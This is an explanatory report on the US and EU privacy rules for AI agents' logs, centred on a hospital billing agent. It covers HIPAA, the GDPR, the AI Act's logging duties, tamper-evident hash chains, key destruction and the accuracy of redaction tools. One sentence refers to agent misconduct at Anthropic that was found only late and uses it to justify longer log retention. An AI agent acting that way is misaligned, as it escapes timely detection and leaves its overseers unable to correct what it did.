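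The courts protect therapy separately from HIPAA. *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) concerned Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer who received counselling from a licensed social worker after she shot and killed a man. His family sued and demanded the social worker's notes. The Supreme Court recognised a privilege for what a patient and a licensed psychotherapist, including a licensed social worker, tell each other in confidence during diagnosis or treatment. It refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against the patient's privacy in each case, because patients would then never know in advance whether they could speak freely.

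The psychotherapist-patient privilege recognized in *Jaffee v. Redmond* belongs to the patient, so a hospital should not hand over an agent's copy of a therapy conversation merely because the hospital has no objection. The privilege probably doesn't protect a conversation with a chatbot acting as a therapist, since *Jaffee* relied on a relationship with a licensed professional. A court might decide otherwise if a therapist had assigned the chatbot as part of treatment.

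Records from many addiction treatment programmes have stronger protection under a separate set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2. Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* describes an HHS rule that revised Part 2's requirements on consent, redisclosure and enforcement, and gave HIPAA's covered entities until 16 February 2026 to update their privacy notices. Some of the changes apply to ordinary hospitals because they receive records from these programmes.

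Under the revised rules, a patient can give one consent for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations. A hospital that receives records under that consent can generally share them again as HIPAA allows. But nobody may use the records, or testimony about their contents, against the patient in a legal proceeding without the patient's consent or a special court order, and a qualified protective order under HIPAA does not meet this requirement.

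Agents make this restriction easy to overlook. A programme must attach a notice when it discloses records under a patient's consent. If an agent reads such a record and writes "history of opioid treatment" in its reasoning, the log will contain the phrase but not the notice. A lawyer who later searches the log can't tell that the phrase came from a protected record. The hospital can block the billing agent from opening these records, or have its software label each log entry with the sources the agent had read by that point.

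### Enforcement and AI note-taking

OCR has penalised organisations for ignoring their logs. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, in Florida, agreed to pay $5.5 million after someone used a former employee's login to open patients' records daily for about a year, affecting some 80,000 people. Memorial had not regularly reviewed its records of system activity, even though it had identified the danger in its own risk analyses. A hospital that saves every agent transcript but never reviews them would be in a similar position.

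As of early December 2026, OCR does not appear to have announced a penalty over patient information in an AI agent's log. But companies that sell AI agents have had breaches. In 2025 Serviceaide, whose software includes agents for technical support, reported that a database with information on about 483,000 patients of Catholic Health, a hospital network in New York State, had been open to the internet for several weeks. It isn't clear whether the database held agents' logs.

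Tools that listen to appointments and draft doctors' notes have led to more direct disputes. They make a recording or transcript, which resembles an agent's log, and then a much shorter note for the chart. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over its use of one such tool, made by Abridge. He alleges that the tool recorded his appointment without his consent and that his chart falsely stated he had agreed. The claims rely on California law because HIPAA gives patients no right to sue.

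HIPAA doesn't apply in Canada, but a case there shows the risk of such a tool acting unprompted. In September 2024 an Otter note-taking assistant joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting about liver patients. It had access to the calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital the year before, and the invitation was still there. The assistant recorded the discussion and emailed a summary to 65 people, including 12 who no longer worked at the hospital. A privacy agreement with the hospital's own suppliers would not have covered a tool on a former employee's account, so the hospital would have needed to cancel the old invitation or block the assistant from the meeting.

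### Changes to the rules

In January 2025, HHS proposed replacing much of the Security Rule's flexibility with specific requirements, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS also reclassified the project as a "long term" action. The firm expects only some of the proposals to survive. For now, the existing short requirement to record and examine activity still applies.

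HHS had planned to publish its Privacy Rule changes in August 2026. It published them on 19 November, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026).

Of the new rule's changes, the shorter deadline for answering patients' requests for their records affects logs most clearly. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that organisations must respond within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension. If the hospital's staff use transcripts to make decisions about patients, the hospital will have half as long to find the relevant passages and remove other people's details. The rule also defines an electronic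 health record broadly enough to include billing data. Organisations get extra time to revise qualifying business associate agreements.

The 2021 proposal behind the new rule would also have relaxed the minimum-necessary limit for health insurers. NCVHS (2026), a federal advisory committee on health data, summarised the exception as covering disclosures to insurers for coordinating an individual patient's care. An appeal over an unpaid MRI isn't care coordination, so the exception would not help the billing agent.

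Gayed highlights a new permission to share protected health information without the patient's authorisation with social services agencies and community organisations that help coordinate the patient's care. A hospital's AI agent could use it to ask a housing agency for help with a patient who keeps missing appointments. Many such agencies are not covered entities, so HIPAA may protect the hospital's log of the exchange but not the agency's.

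### Health chats outside HIPAA

Most conversations about health with consumer chatbots fall outside HIPAA, because someone who describes a symptom on a personal account is not dealing with a covered entity or its contractor. If a hospital offers the same model to its patients through its own website, HIPAA normally applies, because the model's provider is then working for the hospital. The new Privacy Rule may move more records outside HIPAA. Pennic describes the rule's provisions for free transfers to personal health applications, which patients choose and covered entities do not manage.

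Federal consumer law protects some health information that HIPAA does not cover. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead users about privacy, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to report breaches, including disclosures that users did not authorise. In 2023 GoodRx, a service for finding cheaper prescription drugs, agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the first case under that rule. The commission had accused it of sharing health information with advertising companies without telling users.

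State laws go further than HIPAA but vary widely. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, requires consent to collect consumer health data that isn't needed to provide the service a user requested. Users can demand deletion, including from backups, and can sue over violations, rights that HIPAA doesn't give patients. The act exempts PHI covered by HIPAA, so it would do little to restrict the hospital's own logs. Nevada has a similar law, but individuals can't enforce it in court. California applies its medical confidentiality law to some health apps, and Texas defines "covered entity" broadly enough to include many businesses that merely possess PHI.

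An employee can move patient information out of HIPAA's reach by pasting it into a personal chatbot account. If a hospital billing specialist does this with a chart to get help with an appeal, the hospital has probably made an unauthorised disclosure and must assess whether it was a breach. The chatbot company has no business associate agreement with the hospital, so it holds the chart under its consumer terms and whichever state laws apply.

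## European duties to keep logs and to keep little

Unlike HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data held by almost any organisation. It forbids keeping that data for longer than its purpose requires. The UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 will require organisations that use certain AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, attributes the tension between the two laws to their different origins, the AI Act in product safety regulation and the GDPR in the protection of a fundamental right.

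### Which agents the AI Act covers

The logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex III also lists deciding on a public authority's behalf who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, and setting prices for life and health insurance. The second group is mainly AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

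The Act applies to agents but has no separate category for them, according to CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by France's advisory council on AI, published by the CNIL, the country's data protection authority. An agent's classification therefore depends on its intended job. If the invented billing run took place in the EU, the hospital's agent would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III does not mention appeals over unpaid claims. An agent that decided for a public health insurance fund whether a patient qualified for the scan probably would be. A private insurer's agent is harder to place, because the annex covers pricing but does not clearly cover refusing a claim.

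Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The exemption is unavailable to systems that profile people. Profiling includes evaluating people's health automatically, so an agent that reads charts to assess patients could rarely qualify. Under Article 25, a deployer can also become the legal provider of a high-risk system by having a general-purpose agent rank job applicants, a change of purpose that may take only one sentence of instructions.

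These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The logging article now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Until those dates, the AI Act does not require European deployers to keep logs, but the GDPR already limits any logs they choose to keep.

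### Events or content

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks from the system or substantial changes to it, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Most of the duty falls on a deployer that runs the agent on its own servers, but the provider may control more of the log if the agent is hosted. Both articles require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise.

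Article 12 requires logs of particular input data only from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At a minimum, those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require them to record other inputs. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require content, but did not require it of other high-risk systems. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance documentation, overstates the rule by listing the biometric items as minimum requirements for high-risk systems generally.

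A list of actions alone might still not be enough, because the logs have to serve the article's purposes. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each time the model produces an output, with metadata, so that staff can identify inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. Suppose the public fund's agent misread the patient's physiotherapy dates. An investigator would need the text it read, but the log could refer to the right version of the chart instead of copying it. If the agent had relied on a web page that later changed, the log would need to include the relevant extract.

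*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log that met this objection would record who handed over a task, who reviewed the result and how they corrected mistakes. It would need more detail about the approval in entry 10 of the hospital's transcript, but not necessarily more of the chart in entry 4.

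The deference to data protection law is harder to interpret, because the GDPR sets no fixed retention period that could replace the six months. A deployer could hardly cite it to justify deleting every required log after 30 days. The better reading is that the six months applies to the events Article 12 requires to be logged, while the GDPR governs how much personal data may be logged with them. A deployer whose software logs everything by default should change that setting before the duty begins, or others may argue that it must keep the extra logs for six months too.

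### What the GDPR demands of a log

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For the billing agent, that is the hospital. Four principles in Article 5 matter most here:

- Purpose limitation: the hospital must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require.
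- Storage limitation: the hospital may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purposes require.
- Accountability: the hospital must be able to demonstrate that it follows the other principles.

Accountability is a reason to keep records, and the other three limit what goes into them. As under HIPAA, it can be enough to log which chart sections an agent opened, without their text.

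Purpose limitation also restricts how the hospital may use a log. A transcript kept to investigate errors can't automatically be used to train a model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission revealed in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages reached through agents and similar tools. The commission told them this would breach the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. The statement concerns training, not logging, but the commission also worried that people who write to someone whose agent reads the inbox probably don't know that it does, and that worry applies directly to transcripts.

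Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims, and providing or managing healthcare under a duty of professional secrecy. A European hospital could probably rely on the healthcare exception to have an agent prepare an appeal, but it would struggle to justify storing a copy of the patient's depression treatment records for a dispute about a spinal scan.

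An agent can also create health data that nobody gave it. *Tech futures*, a January 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, lists unintended inference of such sensitive data among the new risks of agents. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. A sentence in the model's reasoning that deduces an illness from a prescription needs the same protection as a diagnosis.

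Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased when, for example, the controller no longer needs it or used it unlawfully. There are exceptions for free expression, public health, archiving or research, and bringing or defending legal claims. The controller may also refuse if it needs the data to comply with EU or national law. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, they will justify keeping the required record of an event, but not every file attached to it.

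Erasure is hard to carry out in an agent system. CIANum points out that a person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it went, or which organisation to ask. IAPP's *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI* proposes solving this with a searchable trace of the agent's plan, its tool calls, the categories of data involved and where the data went. Such a trace would help a hospital answer requests, and recording categories is much less intrusive than recording the data. The plan and tool calls can still include a patient's name, so the trace needs its own expiry date.

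### Keeping a transcript past six months

The AI Act requires deployers to keep certain logs for at least six months. This minimum does not entitle them to keep full transcripts for that long or oblige them to delete everything afterwards. Under the GDPR, deployers need a separate reason for each longer period.

| Reason for keeping the full transcript | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| A complaint or lawsuit about a particular run | A strong reason to keep that run until the dispute ends |
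| A serious incident under investigation | Covers runs that could help explain it |
| A retention law, such as one on medical records | Usually covers the chart itself, not the agent's copy |
| A claim that someone might bring later | May justify a restricted archive of selected evidence, but seldom every transcript |
| Testing or improving the agent | A small sample with patients' details removed will often do |
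| Possible usefulness in future | None |

The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will give some providers more reason to consider the possibility of a later claim. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. The rules concern injury, property damage and data loss, so they matter more for an agent that adjusts a patient's medication than for one that files appeals.

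The risk of discovering misconduct late, as happened at Anthropic, justifies keeping logs longer for agents that can do serious damage, but it does not justify keeping complete patient charts in a billing agent's logs for two years. In 2021 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommended keeping ordinary access logs for six months to a year, and allowed up to three years in some justified cases. A transcript that contains medical records is far more intrusive than those logs, so a deployer would need better reasons to keep it as long.

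### Regulators on agents' logs

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, has not settled how the two laws fit together. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026. In July, CIANum still expected them by the end of the year and suggested that the EDPB address agents specifically in later work. The guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December.

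Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has given the most detailed advice. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) says that logs make an agent's actions traceable and deter abuse, but become "hyper-surveillance" when they record more about users than privacy and security require. The AEPD is especially concerned about components that serve several tasks. If a hospital uses one language model for billing, recruitment and patient letters, the model's own log will combine data about the same people from all three.

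It proposes separating the logs. The shared model's log would record each request's source and type, but not its content. Each task would have its own log, which could hold content under that task's rules and expiry date. The hospital could then delete billing transcripts without affecting its recruitment records, and a thief who broke into the model's log would find no request content.

Elsewhere in the same guidance, however, the AEPD recommends recording the information that all reasoning processes handle and the sources and services they use. It also suggests keeping the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control the model's randomness, so that a decision can be repeated. A hospital that did all of this for every run would have a fuller transcript than the one in the example. The AEPD presents these as measures to choose from and warns against accumulating them without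 evidence that they work. Repeatability might justify keeping this much data for an agent that helps choose treatments, but rarely for one that books appointments.

French advice also combines detailed tracing with limited storage. CIANum wants users to be able to see, for each task, which personal data an agent used, which other agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. It also proposes giving each agent a separate memory of limited size whose contents expire automatically. The CNIL followed in August with a non-binding article on how to comply with the GDPR when using agents, according to TrustArc (2026).

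The ICO worries that organisations will define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks. Narrowing a purpose from "assisting the billing department", which could justify logging almost anything, to "checking who approved each appeal" limits what the log needs to contain. The ICO also criticises systems with no means of monitoring or stopping an agent, so it does not oppose logging itself. Inside Privacy's summary, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, describes the report as early thinking rather than formal guidance and mentions no suggested retention period.

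### Employees in the log

The hospital's transcript also records its billing specialist's instructions and corrections, the times she worked and how long she spent on each approval. The AEPD advises recording only what traceability and security require, replacing users' names with codes and setting expiry dates. But it also lists detecting abuse by employees as one purpose of traceability, so somebody must be able to connect a code to a person when there is good reason.

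Human oversight makes these two duties harder to reconcile. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. CIANum stresses that a human reviewer must have real influence over the outcome, not just give formal approval. If the public fund's reviewer approved 200 of its agent's refusals in an hour, the timestamps would be strong evidence that nobody had reviewed them properly. But a manager could also use the timestamps to rank staff by speed, which would encourage them to approve refusals without proper review. The fund should state in advance that the timestamps are for checking whether reviews are real, and rule out using them to rank staff.

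In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an employee dismissed after his employer read his private messages on a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content of his messages. The European court told national courts to distinguish between monitoring the flow of communications and monitoring their content. An employer could more easily defend a record that a specialist used an agent at 14:32 than a stored copy of everything she typed.

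National employment law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council generally has a say before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring staff. The AI Act classes AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. If the hospital had a second agent score its specialists from the billing agent's logs, the Act would require the second agent to keep logs, even though it does not require this of the billing agent.

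### Confidential legal advice in Europe

The lawyers' memo might have less protection in Europe than in the United States. In 2003 the European Commission inspected the British offices of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, and its subsidiary Akcros in a competition investigation. Officials copied emails between a manager and one of Akzo's in-house lawyers, who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that the emails were not privileged because an in-house lawyer was not independent enough of the company, regardless of the professional rules that applied.

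The ruling applies to the Commission's competition investigations. National rules vary, and English law, for example, protects in-house lawyers' advice. In the Commission's investigations, EU privilege covers communications made for a client's defence with an independent lawyer entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. An agent that summarised an in-house memo would create another unprotected copy. In *Hilti* (1990), an EU court protected internal notes that only reported an outside lawyer's advice. A log entry that only reported such advice might also be protected, but entry 6 mixes advice with medical facts and a separate plan.

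A UK immigration tribunal commented on AI and privilege in *Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), after a solicitor admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* quotes Judge Fiona Lindsley as saying that this places the information "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. She contrasted ChatGPT, which she called "open source", with closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

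The remark does not bind the High Court but is likely to be persuasive, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Knowledge Collection* (2026). The barrister Peter Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the remark. The remark's technical description is certainly poor, because ChatGPT is not open-source software and typing a document into it does not publish it. English courts have long accepted that a client can share a privileged document in confidence with one outsider without losing the privilege against everyone else. A business agent under a contract that forbids training and disclosure resembles the closed tools the judge described, but the same agent might paste a privileged paragraph into a public service while using a tool.

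### When an American court orders preservation

European deletion duties can conflict with a US court order. Suppose a German hospital runs its agent on an American provider's model and has instructed the provider to delete transcripts after 30 days. A US judge in an unrelated case then orders the provider to keep everything. Under the GDPR, the provider is a "processor" because it handles data on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 requires it to follow the hospital's instructions unless EU or member state law requires otherwise, and that exception does not cover a US court order.

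For the same reason, the provider can't rely on the GDPR's provisions for legal obligations, either as a ground for keeping the data or as an exception to erasure. The exception for legal claims is more promising because its wording is not limited to European courts. It could cover transcripts relevant to the American case, but it would be hard to apply to every German patient's chart that passed through the model. In 2025, the order to OpenAI covered Europeans' chats in much the same way until the parties agreed to exempt most of them.

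Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The GDPR's other grounds for transfers still apply, including one for transfers necessary for legal claims. In 2018 guidance, the EDPB accepted that this ground can cover US discovery, but it told companies to consider first whether anonymised data would be enough, and then whether data with names replaced by codes would be.

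American judges do not treat such rules as decisive. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law forbidding disclosure did not stop an American court from ordering it. Judges are supposed to weigh the importance of the evidence, the precision of the request, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and both countries' interests. A provider that loses this argument may have to choose between contempt of court in the United States and a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

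Storing the transcripts in Frankfurt would not remove the risk, because US courts consider whether a company controls the data, regardless of where the server is. Zero data retention would remove most of the risk, but only for orders addressed to the provider.

If an American court has jurisdiction over the hospital itself, it can order the hospital to produce its own logs. A European deployer of a high-risk agent will be in a similar position once the AI Act's rules apply, and the Act will require it to keep at least six months of logs. Whether those logs hold events or transcripts will largely determine how much of its patients' medical history a US opponent can request.

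## Recording an action without keeping its content

A hospital that keeps a log of events instead of transcripts still has to persuade an investigator that nobody edited the log. It may also need to prove what an email contained after deleting its own copy. Standard cryptography can help with both. Other methods keep the content for a while but restrict who can read it, or extract what overseers need before deleting it.

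### Chaining the entries together

A hash function, written H, turns any piece of data into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

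The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Suppose someone at the hospital changes the filing time in record 11 from 14:32 to 14:12. An auditor who recomputes h(11) gets a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the culprit also replaces the stored h(11), h(12) no longer matches, because the hospital's software computed it from the old h(11). To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every later hash. That is easy for someone who controls the whole log, so the hospital should regularly send its latest hash to an outsider, who can then detect a rewritten chain.

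In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. Checking the hash chain exposed the tampering at nine. The check missed changes to the final event because no later hash depended on it. A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action.

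A log designed never to change also permanently keeps any private information written to it. If record 4 describes the patient's treatment for depression, deleting that passage breaks the chain just as tampering would. The hospital can avoid this problem by keeping the passage out of the chain from the start.

### Committing to a value without revealing it

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without disclosing it:

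c = H(s, v)

Here v is the value, such as the patient's record number, and s is a salt, a random string that the hospital keeps secret. The hospital puts the hash c in the log and stores s and v elsewhere. To prove later which patient an entry concerned, it reveals s and v so that anyone can recompute c. It can't substitute another patient's number, because finding a different input with the same hash is infeasible.

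The salt is essential because without it, anyone with the log could work out the record numbers. Suppose record numbers have seven digits and the hospital logs only H(v). There are ten million possible numbers, and a modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so it could hash them all in about a hundredth of a second and find the match. With a secret 128-bit salt, an attacker would also have to guess the salt, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion such cards would need about ten trillion years to try every salt with a single record number.

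Each entry needs a fresh salt. If the hospital reused one, the same patient would produce the same commitment every time, and a reader could follow that patient through the log.

Once the hospital destroys the salt, nobody can recover the value from the log, and the chain still verifies because c has not changed. The hospital can also no longer prove what the value was, so a legal hold has to cover salts as well as files. Copies of the value in the chart system are unaffected.

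### Deleting content by destroying keys

The hospital can encrypt a whole transcript with a key used only for that transcript, keep the encrypted text in a separate store, and put only a hash of it in the chain. When the retention period ends, the hospital destroys the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, including any on old backups.

*Right to History* (2026) proposes this method for agents' logs but leaves building it to future work. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway for agents' tool calls that can erase an entry's encrypted content but keep the entry and a hash of the content, so the chain still verifies. If that hash is an unsalted hash of the original text, someone could still use it to confirm a guess at a short message after the text is erased. Hashing the encrypted text instead prevents this once the key is gone.

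In Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner's system, a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and each batch key generates a key for each event in that batch. An auditor investigating three events can therefore receive three keys and read only those events. But anyone who obtains the batch key, for example by subpoena, can read the whole batch.

Deriving keys also makes deletion harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key can regenerate it. The master secret can likewise regenerate a batch key. A hospital that wants to delete individual runs would do better to generate a random key for each run and store it separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR's right to erasure depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can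 be linked to a person.

### Proving one entry among a million

To prove that one entry belongs to a simple hash chain, the hospital may have to hand over a long run of other entries or hashes. With a hash tree, it has to hand over far fewer. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. A log of about a million entries needs 20 rounds of pairing, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

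To prove to the insurer that entry 11 was in the log, the hospital discloses that entry and the 20 hashes needed to compute the log's root hash from it. The hashes take up only 640 bytes. The insurer computes the root and compares it with a copy that an outsider received earlier. The insurer learns nothing about other patients, provided the entries include secret salts. Without salts, it could test guesses about the neighbouring entry, whose hash is part of the proof.

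A tree proof cannot show that the hospital has disclosed every relevant entry. It also cannot reveal that the hospital has kept two versions of the log for different audiences, unless both audiences check the same published root. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that logging 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If the hospital and the insurer already trust the same auditor or timestamping service, they could send it the roots instead.

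### Minimising an action field by field

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* uses hashes in a system that must approve an agent's actions as well as record them. The agent's software asks an outside service for permission before each action, and the service writes its decision to a signed hash chain. The service needs some facts to apply a rule such as "no emails outside the company", but it doesn't need the recipient's name. The designers therefore assign every field of every action to one of three tiers:

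- Policy fields matter to a rule and identify nobody. The service receives them unchanged.
- Derived fields matter to a rule but identify someone. The service receives a less specific version.
- Payload fields matter to no rule. The service does not receive them.

The table shows the paper's example of an email.

| Field | Original value | Tier | What the service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jane.Doe@Customer.COM | Derived | customer.com |
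| Subject | patient 778812 discharge summary | Payload | Nothing |
| Size of the text | 2,048 bytes | Policy | 2,048 bytes |
| Attachments | Hashes of two files | Derived | The number 2 |

The agent's software hashes the complete set of original values before removing any of them, and records the hash in the log. An auditor who later obtains the original values can check them against the hash. Because the hash doesn't depend on the tiers, the operator can move a field to another tier without invalidating old entries.

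In derived fields, the system keeps only the domain of an email address and the host name of an outside service's web address. It records a route within that service as a pattern with the identifiers replaced, and a file's location as a folder. For a payee, it records only whether the payee is on an approved list. If nobody has classified a field, the system treats it as payload and sends none of it.

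The designers classified 19 fields from five types of action. Eleven were policy fields. The other eight (42%), six derived and two payload, never left in their original form. The fields come from the designers' own set of rules, and the system runs only in a few private pilots, so other organisations' proportions may differ.

An early version replaced file-path segments that looked like identifiers, but it missed "patient-record-778812" because the number was embedded in a longer name. A test that searched the entire output for the number caught the leak. The designers now drop the last part of every path, so operators can no longer write rules about particular file names or types. Other leaks remain, such as the name of a specialist medical service, which can suggest what is wrong with a patient.

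The hash has a more serious weakness, because it includes no secret salt. Suppose an email has no attachments, and someone with the log knows the recipient's address and how the hospital words its subject lines. They could compute the hash for each of the million possible six-digit patient numbers and find the one that matches. Adding a random salt to the original values would stop this attack without changing the rest of the design.

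The hash also depends on the agent's software reporting the original values accurately, since the service never sees them. The designers argue that a customer who lied would be forging evidence about itself. But in a lawsuit, a hospital might want evidence of a more innocent email than the one it sent. The insurer could expose a false recipient, subject or attachment by producing the email it received, but not a change in the wording, because the example hashes only the size of the email's text. To settle a dispute over wording, the hospital would need to add a commitment to the text.

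Administrators can also increase disclosure by accident. If one moves the subject line from payload to policy, the service starts receiving every subject line, and because this doesn't block any action, nobody is alerted. Customers can set a limit that their administrators cannot exceed, but it is off by default.

### A record of each run and a record of the system

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder keeps much more about each action. It encrypts and stores the complete parameters and results, and the chain holds hashes and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses on the history of the system itself.

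| | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What did the agent do in this run? | Which version was in use, and who approved it? |
| Entries | Proposed action, rule checks, approval, execution, effects, sources, software versions and delegation | Training, testing, deployment, changes of settings, approvals and exceptions |
| Content | Encrypted, outside the chain | Hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to restricted logs |
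| Protection against tampering | Hash chain, tree and published root | Hash chain, with signatures as an option |
| Main gap | Actions that bypass the recorder | The prototype does not protect confidentiality |

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid logging it. At the hospital, that would remove entry 6, which paraphrases the lawyers' advice and is the best evidence of why the appeal led with nerve symptoms. In tests mainly on synthetic data, the recorder added about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes.

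Structured entries also spare investigators from reading unrelated material. In one test, a text search for the rule check on a harmful action returned 79 matches, but only one was correct. A search of the structured fields returned only the correct one.

Ojewale and colleagues consider a hospital where patients' follow-up care was delayed after an AI tool drafted their doctors' notes. Their audit trail would show which version of the tool and which templates the hospital was using, and who had approved them. But someone would still have to read the charts to find out whether the tool caused the delays. The billing agent's standing instructions may change from month to month, so the hospital needs this kind of history for them as well as a record of each appeal.

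### How much automatic redaction misses

Redaction software searches text for names, dates and other identifying details and removes them. It can catch nearly every detail and still leave at least one in many documents. If a transcript contains 50 identifiers and the software catches each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of catching all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. About 40% of such transcripts would therefore contain at least one identifier after redaction. To reduce that share to 1%, the software would have to catch about 99.98% of identifiers.

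*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools on 100 real notes about children with cancer, each containing about 53 identifiers. In the main comparison, no tool caught 99% of the identifiers. The last column below applies the same calculation to these results.

| Tool | Identifiers caught | Share of 50-identifier transcripts with a leak, if misses are independent |
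|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 87% |
| OpenMed PII, a specialised model | 80.1% | Over 99.9% |
| Stanford TiDE, a redaction system for hospitals | 75.9% | Over 99.9% |

Other tests have gone better. Palacios and colleagues cite one by Wiest and colleagues, in which language models removed about 99.2% of identifying information from 250 clinical letters in another language. Even at that rate, about a third of transcripts originally containing 50 identifiers would still contain at least one.

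Misses are not really independent, because a tool that misses a hospital's abbreviation once will probably miss it every time. Leaks may therefore occur in fewer transcripts than the table suggests. Many would also be minor, since 72% of the identifiers in the notes were dates. But an agent's log may contain far more than 50 identifiers because it repeats the same documents.

The comparison understates TiDE's performance, because TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues withheld the list so that every tool had the same information. A hospital could supply the list, because its agent already has the patient's chart open.

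Telling the model which kinds of local identifiers to look for also helps. Of 211 identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 missed, 61 were local ones such as building names and the hospital's initials. When the researchers named most of these categories in the instructions, the model caught 48 of the 61 but also removed more harmless text. The models flagged 414 details that the human annotators had not marked as identifying. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all 49 were identifying, so the human annotations used to measure accuracy were incomplete.

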